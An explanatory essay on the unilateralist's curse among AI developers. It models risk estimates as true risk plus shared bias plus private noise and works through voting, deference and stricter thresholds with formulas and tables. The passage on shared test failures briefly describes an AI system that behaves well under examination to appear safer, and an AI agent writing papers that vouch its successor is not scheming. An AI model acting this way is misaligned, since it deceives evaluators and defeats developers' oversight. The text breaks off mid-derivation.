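# Shared bias and private noise in the unilateralist's curse among AI developers

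## The unilateralist's curse and the three parts of a risk estimate

The unilateralist's curse is the excess of harmful actions that arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, based on its own estimate of the consequences. Suppose ten people could each do something irreversible, each tries to work out whether it would do more good than harm, and one "yes" is enough. The most favourable estimate then decides the matter, and because the estimates are imperfect, it is usually too favourable. The standard account is *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everyone. Another example is the introduction of wild rabbits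 to Australia. Many people could have done it, and Thomas Austin did in 1859 because he thought a few rabbits could do little harm.

Companies that build advanced AI systems may be in the same position, because several train systems of similar ability and each decides for itself whether a system is safe enough to release. BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, points out that some developers could easily misjudge a system as safe, and that some researchers think a single deployment of a capable system with the wrong goals could permanently disempower humanity. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argued that ordinary institutions often contain the problem. For example, a chemist who puts forward a doubtful molecule can rely on later drug testing to catch the side effects. Armstrong expected the curse to matter where society lacks such protection, and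 he named future AI as a case that is new, under-regulated and a source of rare but extreme harm.

How badly the curse would affect AI developers depends on whether they all misjudge the danger in the same way or each make their own mistakes. These two kinds of error lead to different group behavior and need different remedies. The 2016 model covers individual errors, and a small change extends it to shared ones.

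### The 2016 model

Imagine *N* agents who consider the same initiative. Its true value, *V\**, does not depend on who undertakes it, and every agent wants to act if and only if *V\** is positive. Nobody knows *V\**. Each agent sees *V\** plus an error *d*, which is independent of the other agents' errors, and acts if the sum is positive. Write *F(x)* for the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. When the initiative is in truth harmful, so that *V\** is negative, an agent wrongly favours it if its error exceeds −*V\**, and the chance of that is

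$$p = 1 - F(-V^*).$$

All *N* agents hold back with probability $F(-V^*)^N$, since independent probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

$$P = 1 - F(-V^*)^N.$$

Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. With five agents, the chance of action reaches 50 percent at a true value near −1, where the initiative's harm equals one standard deviation of the agents' error. They then hold the true value at −1 and add agents. A single agent acts wrongly 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29 percent with two agents, 40 percent with three and 82 percent with ten. They write that the probability passes 50 percent with just four agents. Their formula actually gives 49.9 percent for four and 57.8 percent for five, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. In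 *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the probability approaches 1 as *N* grows, unless errors have an upper limit too small to make the initiative look good.

The errors in this model are symmetric, but the outcome favors action because one optimistic agent is enough for the group to act. If the true value were +1, the group would miss its chance only if all five agents erred on the side of caution, which happens about once in ten thousand tries. The same arithmetic underlies the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest of many bids tends to exceed what the good is worth. It contrasts with the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, under which the *average* judgment of a large group of fairly competent people comes close to the truth.

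The model assumes that nobody is selfish or in a hurry. Some later writing uses the name for a different problem from the one treated here. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which presents an economic model of a race between AI developers, uses "Unilateralist's Curse" to mean an incentive to race, strongest for the developer that most fears a catastrophe and most distrusts its rival's safeguards. That incentive may well be a real danger, but it does not depend on anyone making an estimation error.

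The agents are also naive, in that each acts on its own estimate as though the others' restraint carried no information. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, an online reply, proves that perfectly rational altruists would not all behave this way. An agent's choice matters only if everyone else has held back, in which case they probably had evidence against acting. Bostrom and colleagues had already made much the same point, but doubted that real people could do the calculation.

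### Risk, bias and noise

For AI developers it is more natural to speak of risk than of value, so the sign turns round: high numbers are now bad. Let $r_i$ be the risk that developer *i* believes a release to carry. The equation on which everything later rests is

$$r_i = R + B + e_i.$$

*R* is the true risk. *B* is the shared bias, the part of the error that is the same for every developer on the decision at hand. $e_i$ is the private noise, the part of developer *i*'s error that is independent of the other developers' errors. A developer proceeds if $r_i$ is below *L*, the highest risk it would accept.

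Weighing a suitcase shows the difference between shared and private errors. The airline's limit is 23 kilos and the case weighs 24. The family's bathroom scale reads two kilos light, and each family member misreads the needle slightly because they see it from a different height. The fault in the scale is a shared error. It affects every reading, so having more people look doesn't remove it. The misreading is a private error, a bit high for one person and a bit low for another. Anyone who reads less than 23 may take the case to the airport.

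| Symbol | Meaning | In the suitcase example |
|---|---|---|
| $r_i$ | risk as developer *i* estimates it | one person's reading |
| *R* | true risk | 24 kilos |
| *B* | shared bias (negative = optimistic) | −2 kilos, the faulty scale |
| $e_i$ | private noise, with standard deviation σ | the misread needle |
| *L* | limit below which a developer proceeds | 23 kilos |
| *m* = *R* − *L* | safety margin | 1 kilo |
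| *N* | number of developers able to act | readers of the scale |

The safety margin *m* measures how far the true risk lies above the limit. When *m* is positive, a decision to proceed is a wrong go-ahead, and substituting the equation into the rule $r_i < L$ gives the condition for one:

$$B + e_i < -m.$$

So *m* is the amount of optimism, from any source, needed to turn a correct refusal into a wrong release. With no shared bias and σ = 1, a margin of 1 is the case *V\** = −1 above.

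The equation adds errors to the truth, and probabilities do not take kindly to that. An estimate cannot undershoot a 5 percent risk by ten points. The usual way out is the log-odds scale, on which a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale 1 percent is −4.6, 10 percent is −2.2, 50 percent is 0, and there is no floor or ceiling to bump against. An error of −1 divides the odds by about 2.7, wherever one starts. To get a feeling for the unit: Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and that range is 1.1 units wide. (His figure concerns AI as a whole, and a release decision would concern one system.)

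Suppose a release has a 5 percent true risk of catastrophe, and developers would accept 1 percent. The margin is 1.65 in log-odds. If the shared bias is −1 and one developer's private noise is −0.8, that developer estimates the risk at 0.86 percent and goes ahead. It would have stopped with only one of these errors, because its estimate would have been 2.3 percent without the shared bias and 1.9 percent without the private noise. A second developer, with the same shared bias but private noise of +0.3, estimates 2.5 percent and rightly holds back, although it also badly underestimates the risk.

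On a single decision *B* is just an unknown number. Over many decisions, about different systems in different years, it varies, with some mean and with a variance τ². Private noise has mean zero and variance σ². The error correlation,

$$\rho = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

is the shared part of the error variance. At ρ = 0 the developers' errors vary independently, and at ρ = 1 they all make one and the same error. It would be a mistake to read ρ as "how bad things are". In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, two judges who each err a fifth of the time yield at least one error in 36 percent of cases when their errors are independent and in only 20 percent when they share them fully, though the chance that both err rises from 4 to 20 percent.

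The correlation ρ also does not depend on the mean of *B*. If developers all underrated every risk by the same amount, τ² and therefore ρ would be zero, even though they would all be wrong together every time. The mean and variance of the shared bias are separate unknowns, and evidence about one need not bear on the other.

The equation gives neither *R* nor the limit *L* an index *i*, so it treats both as the same for every developer. *R* has no index because the 2016 model assumes that the value of an initiative does not depend on who undertakes it, which is only roughly true for AI. If one company's system is safer than another's, its lower estimate is not an error. The limit can also vary, so two developers with identical estimates can decide differently because one tolerates more risk. In the record of decisions, this would look like private noise even though neither had misjudged anything.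 For both reasons, it is safest to apply the split to several developers' estimates of the *same* release, or of systems so alike that the difference hardly matters.

### What the original authors wrote about dependent errors

The equation extends the 2016 model and develops remarks that Bostrom and colleagues made in passing. They insist that the curse does not arise from bias in the individual estimates, but a footnote in the working paper considers what such a bias would do. If optimism pushes the typical estimate above the true value, they write, the danger grows, and even a single agent might go ahead with something very harmful, but this is "unrelated to the curse". If estimates lean towards caution, the chance of a mistaken action still grows with the number of agents, as long as large enough errors remain possible, and the curse might occasionally offset the excess of caution. They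 suspect that such cases are rare.

Shared optimism is by definition separate from the unilateralist's curse, because the curse concerns what happens when more agents gain the power to act, and a bias can cause harm with only one agent. But the shared bias *B* and the private error $e_i$ add together in the condition for a wrong go-ahead. A shared bias of half the margin halves the private optimism any developer needs to err, so the size of the curse in a given case cannot be calculated without knowing something about the bias.

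Having proposed a "principle of conformity", under which agents hold back from acting alone, they also observe that a majority vote tends to reduce systematic bias at the group level, provided that individual biases are at least partly independent. If a company's culture is persistently optimistic and other companies do not share that bias, it belongs to $e_i$ in the present notation, because private noise must be independent of the *other developers' errors* but need not be random from one year to the next. Read this way, the proviso already distinguishes private from shared error, since a vote can reduce only the biases that differ between voters. A footnote, citing 1992 work by the political scientist Krishna Ladha, adds that some correlation between votes does not harm majority voting.

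In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues also acknowledge that real agents will probably have different prior beliefs, non-independent information and doubts about how many others there are. They say the model could include all this, but it would then be "a far more complex model". Adding *B* captures some of this with little extra complexity. It is crude, though, because an error that two developers share and a third does not (if two laboratories use the same outside testing firm, say) is neither wholly *B* nor wholly $e_i$.

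Others have published such splits for other purposes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) contains the most similar one. In its model, each agent's score for a proposal is a weighted sum of a factor common to all agents and a term specific to that agent. An agent approves if the score falls below a cutoff, and the committee accepts the proposal if at least *k* of *n* agents approve. Setting *k* = 1 gives the unilateralist's situation. Li and Hai call the common part "undiversifiable" and the agent's own part "diversifiable", terms from finance that fit well. They start from an older theory by the economists Sah and Stiglitz about how organisations screen proposals. They also fix each agent's approval rate separately from the common factor, so a constant bias would show up in the approval rate, whereas the equation above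 puts it in the mean of *B*. A fuller version of their model gives every pair of agents its own correlation, which makes it the more detailed tool for laboratories that share a testing firm.

An earlier model, in *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023), divides the evidence itself into observations that agents share and observations that each makes alone. Its agents decide at different times, and when their evidence overlaps, the first to decide is more likely to be wrong than an agent picked at random. This is worrying for a field in which developers compete to be first, although the unilateralist's curse does not require agents to decide at different times. In forecasting research, *Partial Information Framework* (2015) separates a forecaster's deviation from the truth into bias and noise, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026)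 uses a related division into bias, information and noise to study how language models forecast. For teams of language models that estimate quantities, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses nearly the same equation as the one here, with errors on a logarithmic scale and a bias for each question that stays the same however many models join the team.

### Where shared and private error could come from

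Common reading and training are the most obvious source of shared bias. Safety researchers at different companies learn from much the same papers, so a wrong idea in those papers reaches all of them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which an AI agent writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Doubts about how far to trust one paper carry over to the others, so a safety assessment that treats the ten as independent will be overconfident that scheming is very unlikely. Companies that relied on the same ten papers would all share that overconfidence.

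Tests could also mislead everyone. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), observes that a sufficiently capable AI system with bad objectives might have reason to behave well under examination so as to appear safer than it is, which bridges and aeroplanes never do. If the system deceives better than its examiners can detect, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will act later. Carlsmith presents this as a possibility in principle. If it happened, every company whose tests had the same weakness would underestimate the risk.

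Developers also use language models to grade and check other models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated mistakes even when different companies built them. Models may also agree on the size of the existential risk from AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), models at their default settings gave a mean estimate of 10.2 percent, while human experts' estimates did not converge. The models may have learned the number from the same texts. A company that asked a model to help draft its risk assessment could end up using the same figure as its competitors, whether or not it is accurate.

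Incentives are harder to classify. Release brings profit, prestige and a lead over rivals, and these rewards tempt every developer to believe that its system is safe. Accidents also give developers a financial reason for caution. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which directly cost an estimated 20 billion dollars, but he worries about systems that behave well enough to be attractive to deploy and are still dangerous. An incentive can also move the limit on acceptable risk without changing the risk estimate. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds such systems, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would go on without him. Someone who believes this may see the danger clearly and accept more of it, which raises *L* and shrinks *m* in the equation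 without changing *B*.

Selection can also turn purely private errors into a shared bias. Bostrom and colleagues raise it as an objection to letting only those able to undertake an initiative vote on it, since some people are unable because they judged it a bad idea long ago and never developed the means. The same filter would apply to AI developers. Suppose that many groups consider building advanced AI, that their errors about its risk are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that every group whose estimate is above the true risk stays out. Half remain, and their average error is about −0.8σ, although no group influenced another. An observer who sees only the companies that did build would see a common optimism with some private scatter around it. The effect would be weaker if the errors behind the early decision had faded by the time of release, or if some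 of the most worried people had founded companies to do the work more carefully than others.

Private noise comes partly from testing. Each company runs its own tests and keeps the results to itself, and a limited number of tests will reveal a rare fault at one company and miss it at another. Companies also differ in their staff and in how much weight the chief executive gives to the one engineer who objects. Judgment matters more than usual here because extreme events leave little data. Armstrong argues that conclusions about such risks depend heavily on the analyst's choice of model, so different actors reach very different views and the curse gets worse.

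His main example, research that made flu viruses more dangerous, also shows how a safeguard can fail to provide an independent view. When critics challenged the work, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own. Outside reviewers like these might catch a mistake in one laboratory's reasoning, but they would probably miss an assumption that the whole field makes, since they make it too.

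## The chance that at least one developer wrongly proceeds

To see how much each kind of error contributes, hold the shared bias *B* fixed for a moment and let only the private noise vary. A developer wrongly proceeds when its noise falls below −(*m* + *B*). If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the developer holds back with probability Φ((*m* + *B*)/σ). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out at or below a given number. With *B* fixed, the developers' remaining errors are independent, so the chance that all *N* hold back is this probability to the power *N*, and

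$$P(\text{at least one proceeds} \mid B) = 1 - \left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+B}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N.$$

This is the 2016 formula for normal errors, with *m* + *B* in place of the original margin. A negative (optimistic) *B* shrinks the margin that a private error must exceed. For five developers with a margin of 1 and σ = 1, a shared bias of −0.5 raises the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds from 58 to 84 percent, and a shared bias of +0.5 lowers it to 29 percent. Only the ratio of *m* + *B* to σ matters, so halving the private noise reduces the risk as much as doubling the remaining margin.

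### How far the lowest estimate falls

The lowest of the *N* estimates settles whether anyone proceeds. The estimates scatter around *R* + *B*, the group's centre, and the lowest lies on average $\sigma e_N$ below it. The constant $e_N$ is a fixed number for each group size (unlike $e_i$, which is one developer's random error). It is the expected value of the largest of *N* standard normal draws, and the smallest lies equally far out on the other side. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for any rank, which for the largest draw becomes

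$$e_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The result is 0.56 for two developers, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

A shared bias *B* moves every estimate by the same amount, so it does not change the gap between the lowest estimate and the centre. Suppose again that the true risk of catastrophe is 5 percent, with σ = 1 on the log-odds scale. With five developers and no shared bias, the average position of the lowest estimate corresponds to a risk of 1.6 percent. If all five share a bias of −1, the centre drops to 1.9 percent and the lowest estimate to 0.6 percent. In both cases, the odds of catastrophe at the centre are about 3.2 times the odds at the lowest estimate.

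The gap grows in proportion to the private noise σ but only slowly with *N*. Going from ten developers to twenty adds a third of a standard deviation. Still, with twenty developers and no shared bias, the lowest estimate averages 0.8 percent, so at least one would usually proceed if they all accept risks of up to 1 percent.

### Averaging over the shared bias

Because *B* varies from one decision to the next, the overall chance that at least one developer wrongly proceeds is the average of the formula above over all values of *B*.

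Statisticians know this calculation from a different problem. If a researcher runs many tests at once, each with a small chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is called the family-wise error rate. When the test results are correlated, one can split each into a shared part and a private part, work out the answer for a given shared part, and then average. Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, do this with a method that goes back to papers of 1955 and 1973. Das and Bhandari (2019), in *Bound on FWER for correlated normal distribution*, write the result in a form that carries over directly. If each developer's total error has variance 1, and the shared bias is normal with mean zero and variance ρ, then

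$$P = 1 - \mathrm{E}\left[\Phi^N\!\left(\frac{m + \sqrt{\rho}\,Z}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)\right],$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable, √ρ·*Z* is the shared bias, and E stands for the average over *Z*.

When ρ = 0.5, the shared bias *B* and the private noise each have a standard deviation of about 0.71. With five developers and a margin of 1, the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds is 34 percent if *B* is zero, 87 percent if *B* is one standard deviation on the optimistic side, and 4 percent if it is one standard deviation on the cautious side. Averaged over all values of *B*, the chance is 41 percent. Using only the mean value of *B*, which is zero, would underestimate this by nearly eight percentage points.

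This table shows the results of the same calculation for other group sizes and correlations. In every case, the margin is 1, the total error has a standard deviation of 1, and the mean bias is zero.

| Error correlation ρ | 1 developer | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all error private) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
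| 1 (all error shared) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A lone developer wrongly proceeds 16 percent of the time in every row, because the size of its total error doesn't depend on how much is shared bias and how much is private noise. In the top row, each new developer adds another independent chance of a large optimistic error, and with twenty developers a wrong go-ahead is nearly certain. In the bottom row, all developers arrive at the same estimate, so the chance is the same for twenty as for one. In the rows between, each new developer adds some private noise, but less than in the top row. At ρ = 0.5, it takes about a dozen developers to reach the 58 percent chance that five reach when their errors are independent. For any ρ below 1, the chance still approaches certainty as the group grows, but more slowly than with independent errors.

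The chance that at least one of five developers wrongly proceeds falls from 58 to 16 percent because correlation concentrates the mistakes in fewer decisions, not because any developer has become more reliable. In all four rows, an average of 0.79 out of five developers wrongly proceed on each decision (five times 0.159). When at least one developer wrongly proceeds, the average number that do is 1.4 with independent errors, 1.9 at ρ = 0.5, 2.6 at ρ = 0.8 and all five at ρ = 1.

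It is better for the mistakes to coincide if the first release does all the damage, because later releases then add nothing. That is the assumption of the 2016 model, and it suits a catastrophe that a single system could cause. But if the damage grows with the number of dangerous systems in use, the table understates the harm from shared error.

The chance also falls unevenly as ρ rises. For five developers, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers it by 16 percentage points, and raising ρ from 0.8 to 1 lowers it by almost as much. A moderate correlation therefore leaves much of the curse in place. Das and Bhandari (2020), in *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal*, found the same pattern in simulations with few tests and the opposite pattern with very many. Their 2019 paper simulated 10,000 tests, each strict enough that at least one gave a false alarm only 4.9 percent of the time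 when the tests were independent. A correlation of 0.5 cut this by about three quarters, to 1.2 percent. Five developers are too few to expect a similar drop, and *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* (2021) reports that a bound meant for very large numbers of tests fails for small and moderate numbers.

The table assumes that the shared bias is zero on average. If it isn't, one adds its mean to *m* and repeats the calculation. Suppose developers underestimate risk by 0.5 on average, which is half the margin. A lone developer then wrongly proceeds 31 percent of the time instead of 16, and at least one of five developers with ρ = 0.5 does so about 65 percent of the time instead of 41.

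### Adding noise and moving it

Whether the table shows that private noise is worse than shared bias depends on what one compares, and two comparisons are easy to mix up.

If the shared bias stays fixed, adding private noise raises the chance of error for a lone developer, and raises it by more percentage points for a group. Private noise would increase if companies cut their testing budgets and each had less complete evidence about its own system. With a margin of 1 and no shared bias, increasing σ from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2 raises a lone developer's chance of error from 2 to 16 to 31 percent, and the chance that at least one of five errs from 11 to 58 to 84 percent.

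Developers can also turn private noise into shared bias without changing the total error, as in the table. This would happen if five companies closed their own testing teams and all hired one outside firm that was exactly as fallible as each team. No company's estimate would improve, but the chance of at least one wrong go-ahead would fall from 58 to 16 percent, because there would be one chance to make a mistake instead of five. However, if the firm missed a danger, all five companies would miss it.

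In practice, a new source of shared error may add to the existing private noise, in which case the table does not apply. Suppose σ stays at 1 and the standard deviation of the shared bias rises from 0 to 1. A lone developer's chance of error then rises from 16 to 24 percent, but the chance that at least one of five developers errs falls from 58 to 55 percent. The bias is as likely to be cautious as optimistic, and at this level of risk a cautious bias prevents an error by the group slightly more often than an optimistic bias causes one. Anyone assessing a claim that a shared test or assumption makes the curse milder should therefore ask whether it replaced private noise or added to it.

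### When private noise makes matters worse

With a fixed shared bias, more private noise raises the chance of a wrong go-ahead only if *m* + *B* is positive. Without private noise, a developer would then rightly hold back, but noise can push its estimate below the limit. If *m* + *B* is zero, each developer errs half the time, whatever σ is.

If shared underestimation exceeds the margin, the typical developer wrongly proceeds, and only private noise could make it hold back. With a margin of 1 and a shared bias of −2, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 lowers a lone developer's chance of wrongly proceeding from 98 to 69 percent. In a group of five, the chance that at least one proceeds stays above 99 percent, because all five would need a large error on the side of caution at the same time to prevent it.

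When *B* varies from decision to decision, some decisions fall on each side of this line. If the bias is normally distributed, the average chance still rises with σ as long as *m* plus the mean bias is positive. In that case, some of the margin remains in most decisions, and the harm noise does in those decisions outweighs the good it does in the rest.

The curse itself is only the excess over what a lone developer would do. Write *q* for the probability that one developer holds back, given *B*. A lone developer errs with probability 1 − *q* and the group with probability $1 - q^N$, so the excess is

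$$q - q^N.$$

For five developers with a margin of 1 and no shared bias, the excess is 9 percentage points at σ = 0.5 and 42 points at σ = 1. It peaks at 53.5 points when σ is about 2.3, then falls slowly towards 47. Very noisy developers are close to tossing a coin, so a lone developer's error rate approaches 50 percent and the group's approaches 97 percent. Once the group's rate is near that limit, further noise mainly raises the lone developer's rate, which shrinks the excess.

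The excess peaks at $q = N^{-1/(N-1)}$, where its derivative is zero. With twenty developers, it peaks at 81 points when σ is about 0.95, then falls towards 50 as σ increases. With only two developers, it keeps rising towards 25 points.

Armstrong warns that scarce data makes the curse worse. Scarcer data in effect means a larger σ, and he is right as long as the shared bias is smaller than the margin. As σ becomes very large, though, a growing share of the danger would exist even if only one company could build the system, and measures that address only the curse would not reduce that part of the danger.

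### Relaxing the assumptions

These calculations assume that every developer has the same noise and the same limit, which is surely untrue of real companies. If the noise differs, the chance that all hold back is the product of their separate probabilities of holding back, and one careless company can largely determine it. Suppose that four developers have σ = 0.5 and a careless fifth has σ = 2, with a margin of 1 and no shared bias. The chance that at least one wrongly proceeds is 37 percent, and the chance that the careless developer does so is 31 percent. If it were as careful as the others, the group's chance would be 11 percent.

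The average variance in this example is 1, and five developers who each had that variance would reach 58 percent. Using an average noise level in the formula can therefore be badly misleading. A general bound in *Time-like graphical models* (2013) points the same way. On average, the largest absolute error among *n* independent normal errors is at most twice the largest standard deviation times the square root of ln(*n* + 1). The bound therefore depends much more on the noisiest member than on the size of the group.

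Differences between developers' limits act like extra noise. If each developer's limit varies independently around *L* with standard deviation *s*, σ² in the formula becomes σ² + *s*². With σ and *s* both equal to 1, the chance that at least one of five developers wrongly proceeds rises from 58 to 75 percent, where "wrongly" means that the true risk is above the common level *L*. But the remedy is different, because better testing would not stop a company that tolerates more risk.

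The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely rare, perhaps too rare for a subject with so little data. Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common alternative with fatter tails. When scaled to the same standard deviation of 1, it produces more small errors, so the chance that at least one of five developers with independent errors wrongly proceeds at a margin of 1 falls from 58 to 38 percent. At a margin of 3, the chance rises from 0.7 to 3.4 percent. At a margin of 4, it is 1.5 percent, roughly a hundred times the figure under the normal distribution. The standard model may therefore exaggerate the danger in close cases, and it greatly understates the danger for releases that look clearly unacceptable.

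The model also fits poorly when only some developers share errors. Suppose six developers use two testing firms, with three developers at each. Errors within each trio have a correlation of 0.5, and the trios are independent of each other. With a margin of 1, the chance of at least one wrong go-ahead is 54 percent. It would be 65 percent if all six were independent, and 45 percent if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. For normal errors of a given size, raising the correlation between any two developers never raises this chance, so the chance with clusters always lies between the values for full independence and for the within-cluster correlation applied to every pair. For less regular patterns, *Behaviour of FWER in Normal Distributions* derives upper bounds that allow a different non-negative correlation for each pair.

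Finally, the developers in the formula ignore one another. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* drops this assumption in a simpler model, where scientists decide whether to publish a risky paper. The paper is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each scientist receives a private signal that is right with probability *p*. Suppose there are five scientists, *p* = 0.75, and everyone publishes on a favourable signal. A scientist with a favourable signal changes the outcome only if the other four have unfavourable ones. In that case the paper has a 1 in 28 chance of being good, so the scientist should stay silent. But if everyone reasons this way and always stays silent, a scientist can learn nothing from the others' silence, and publishing on a favourable signal makes sense again.

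The scientists can avoid this circularity by randomising. With fifteen scientists and the same accuracy, each one who receives a favourable signal publishes about 15 percent of the time. By the formulas in the reply, a harmful paper then appears 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone naively follows their own signal. However, a good paper stays unpublished 18 percent of the time. Adding more rational scientists can raise or lower the risk of a mistake, depending on how accurate the signals are and how sure the scientists want to be that publishing is beneficial.

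One commenter on the reply objected that all this fails if the noise in the private signals is not independent, and the equation for a risk estimate explains why. A developer that sees its rivals hold back has reason to think that its own private noise is optimistic, but it cannot tell from their restraint how far the centre of the group, *R* + *B*, lies from the true risk. AI companies also find it harder to interpret a rival's inaction than the scientists in the model do, because a rival that has released nothing may have judged its system too dangerous or may not have finished it. A release is easier to interpret, but by then at least one developer has already proceeded.

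## What voting, averaging and deference can and cannot correct

Bostrom and colleagues propose a norm to counter the curse, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, anyone who acts for the common good and could undertake or block an initiative alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the excess the curse would otherwise produce. They describe several rules that would satisfy it: talk the matter over, hold a majority vote, let one party decide, or keep deciding alone but by a stricter standard. These rules act on private noise or the number of deciders, and none removes the shared bias, though open discussion can remove part of it.

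### Talking, voting and naming a decider

If the developers first pool their test results and reasoning, each judges from all the evidence instead of its own part, which cancels much of the private noise. The remaining error is common to everyone, so it no longer matters who is the most optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes deliberation as a sharing of sources, in which evidence that one member had comes to inform everyone's judgment. Bostrom and colleagues see practical limits: talks are slow, the parties may not know who else could act, and the data may be too dangerous to share. People who have all the facts often still disagree.

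Discussion can reduce the shared bias only if somebody knows something about it. A company that has found a fault in a test they all use can tell the others, but sharing only its estimate would not reveal the fault. If nobody has noticed the fault, the pooled evidence contains it too. Robert Aumann published a theorem in 1976 showing that ideally rational people with identical prior beliefs cannot knowingly disagree. Bostrom and colleagues discuss it as a way to lift the curse, though they doubt that it fits real disputes. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only agreement, so developers with a shared bias can still agree on a wrong number.

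A majority vote among those able to act requires less discussion. With five developers, a margin of 1 and independent errors of standard deviation 1, a majority wrongly approves the release 3 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when any one of them may act. A vote also limits the effect of a careless member, because it in effect uses the median estimate. In the group of four careful developers and one careless one, majority rule cuts the chance of a wrong go-ahead from 37 percent to 0.1 percent. Averaging the five estimates would cut it to 1.3 percent, because one extreme estimate can shift the average a long way.

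The benefit of a vote depends on whether the outvoted developers comply. If one of five equally reliable developers ignores the result, the chance of a wrong go-ahead is 17 percent, slightly higher than if that developer were the only one. Bostrom and colleagues wonder whether such a party should have a vote, because it would influence what the others do without giving up any of its own freedom. Where a real vote is impossible, they suggest that each party imagine one and act only if it expects a majority in favour. Even poor guesses about the result help somewhat, provided that the parties who are more optimistic than the rest realise that they are.

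The simplest way to remove the curse is to let one party decide. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to act may do so. This reduces *N* to 1 but doesn't reduce the decider's private noise or the shared bias, so in the running example the chance of error is 16 percent whatever the correlation. A group could do better by choosing the member with the best tests to decide. In the group with the careless member, any of the four careful developers would err only 2 percent of the time.

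Existing institutions can also make the decision. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. Bostrom and colleagues warn that some institutions are biased, and that national laws only move the curse from developers to countries, because the most permissive country then decides. The split between shared bias and private noise depends mostly on where the institution gets its information. A regulator that relies on developers' test reports inherits their shared bias, while one that runs its own tests introduces a new error, which could be larger but will differ at least partly from theirs.

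### A stricter private limit

Even if developers cannot communicate, each can require a lower risk estimate before proceeding. Bostrom and colleagues borrow the idea from auctions, where a sensible bidder allows for the winner's curse by bidding less than the item seems to be worth. A developer should likewise assess the risk on the assumption that its own estimate is the lowest.

In one worked example of the unilateralist's curse, the value of an initiative follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and so does each agent's error. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. If there are two agents, each should act only on an estimate of at least 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1, which is one standard deviation of the error. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that every agent knows the number of agents, knows both distributions, and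 trusts the others to use the same threshold.

The result changes if part of the error is shared. The next table shows the best threshold, recalculated for different values of ρ, with the size of each agent's total error kept at 1 and a mean bias of zero.

| Error correlation ρ | Best threshold, 2 agents | Best threshold, 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
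| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold corrects only for optimistic private noise, so the correction shrinks as private noise decreases. At ρ = 1 all the agents see the same number, so nobody is ever the lone optimist, and the part of the shift that depends on the number of agents disappears. The only caution still appropriate is whatever a single developer would need on its own. A developer that correctly concludes that its rivals' errors closely match its own has less reason to fear the curse, but it could mistakenly infer that its own estimate is more likely to be right.

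### Why no rule fed only by estimates can find the bias

Write *S* = *R* + *B* for the centre of the group's estimates. Developer *i*'s estimate is then *S* + $e_i$. Assume that the distribution of the private noise depends neither on *R* nor on *B*. Now take any rule δ that receives the list of estimates and returns "go" or "stop". It can be a vote, a median, a weighted average or several rounds in which the developers revise their numbers after seeing each other's, and it may include tossing a coin. The chance that it returns "go" is

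$$P(\text{go} \mid R, B) = P\big(\delta(S+e_1, \ldots, S+e_N) = \text{go}\big).$$

The true risk and the bias enter the right-hand side only through their sum. If the true risk were *R* + *B* and there were no bias at all, the sum would be the same, and therefore so would the chance:

$$P(\text{go} \mid R, B) = P(\text{go} \mid R+B,\ 0).$$

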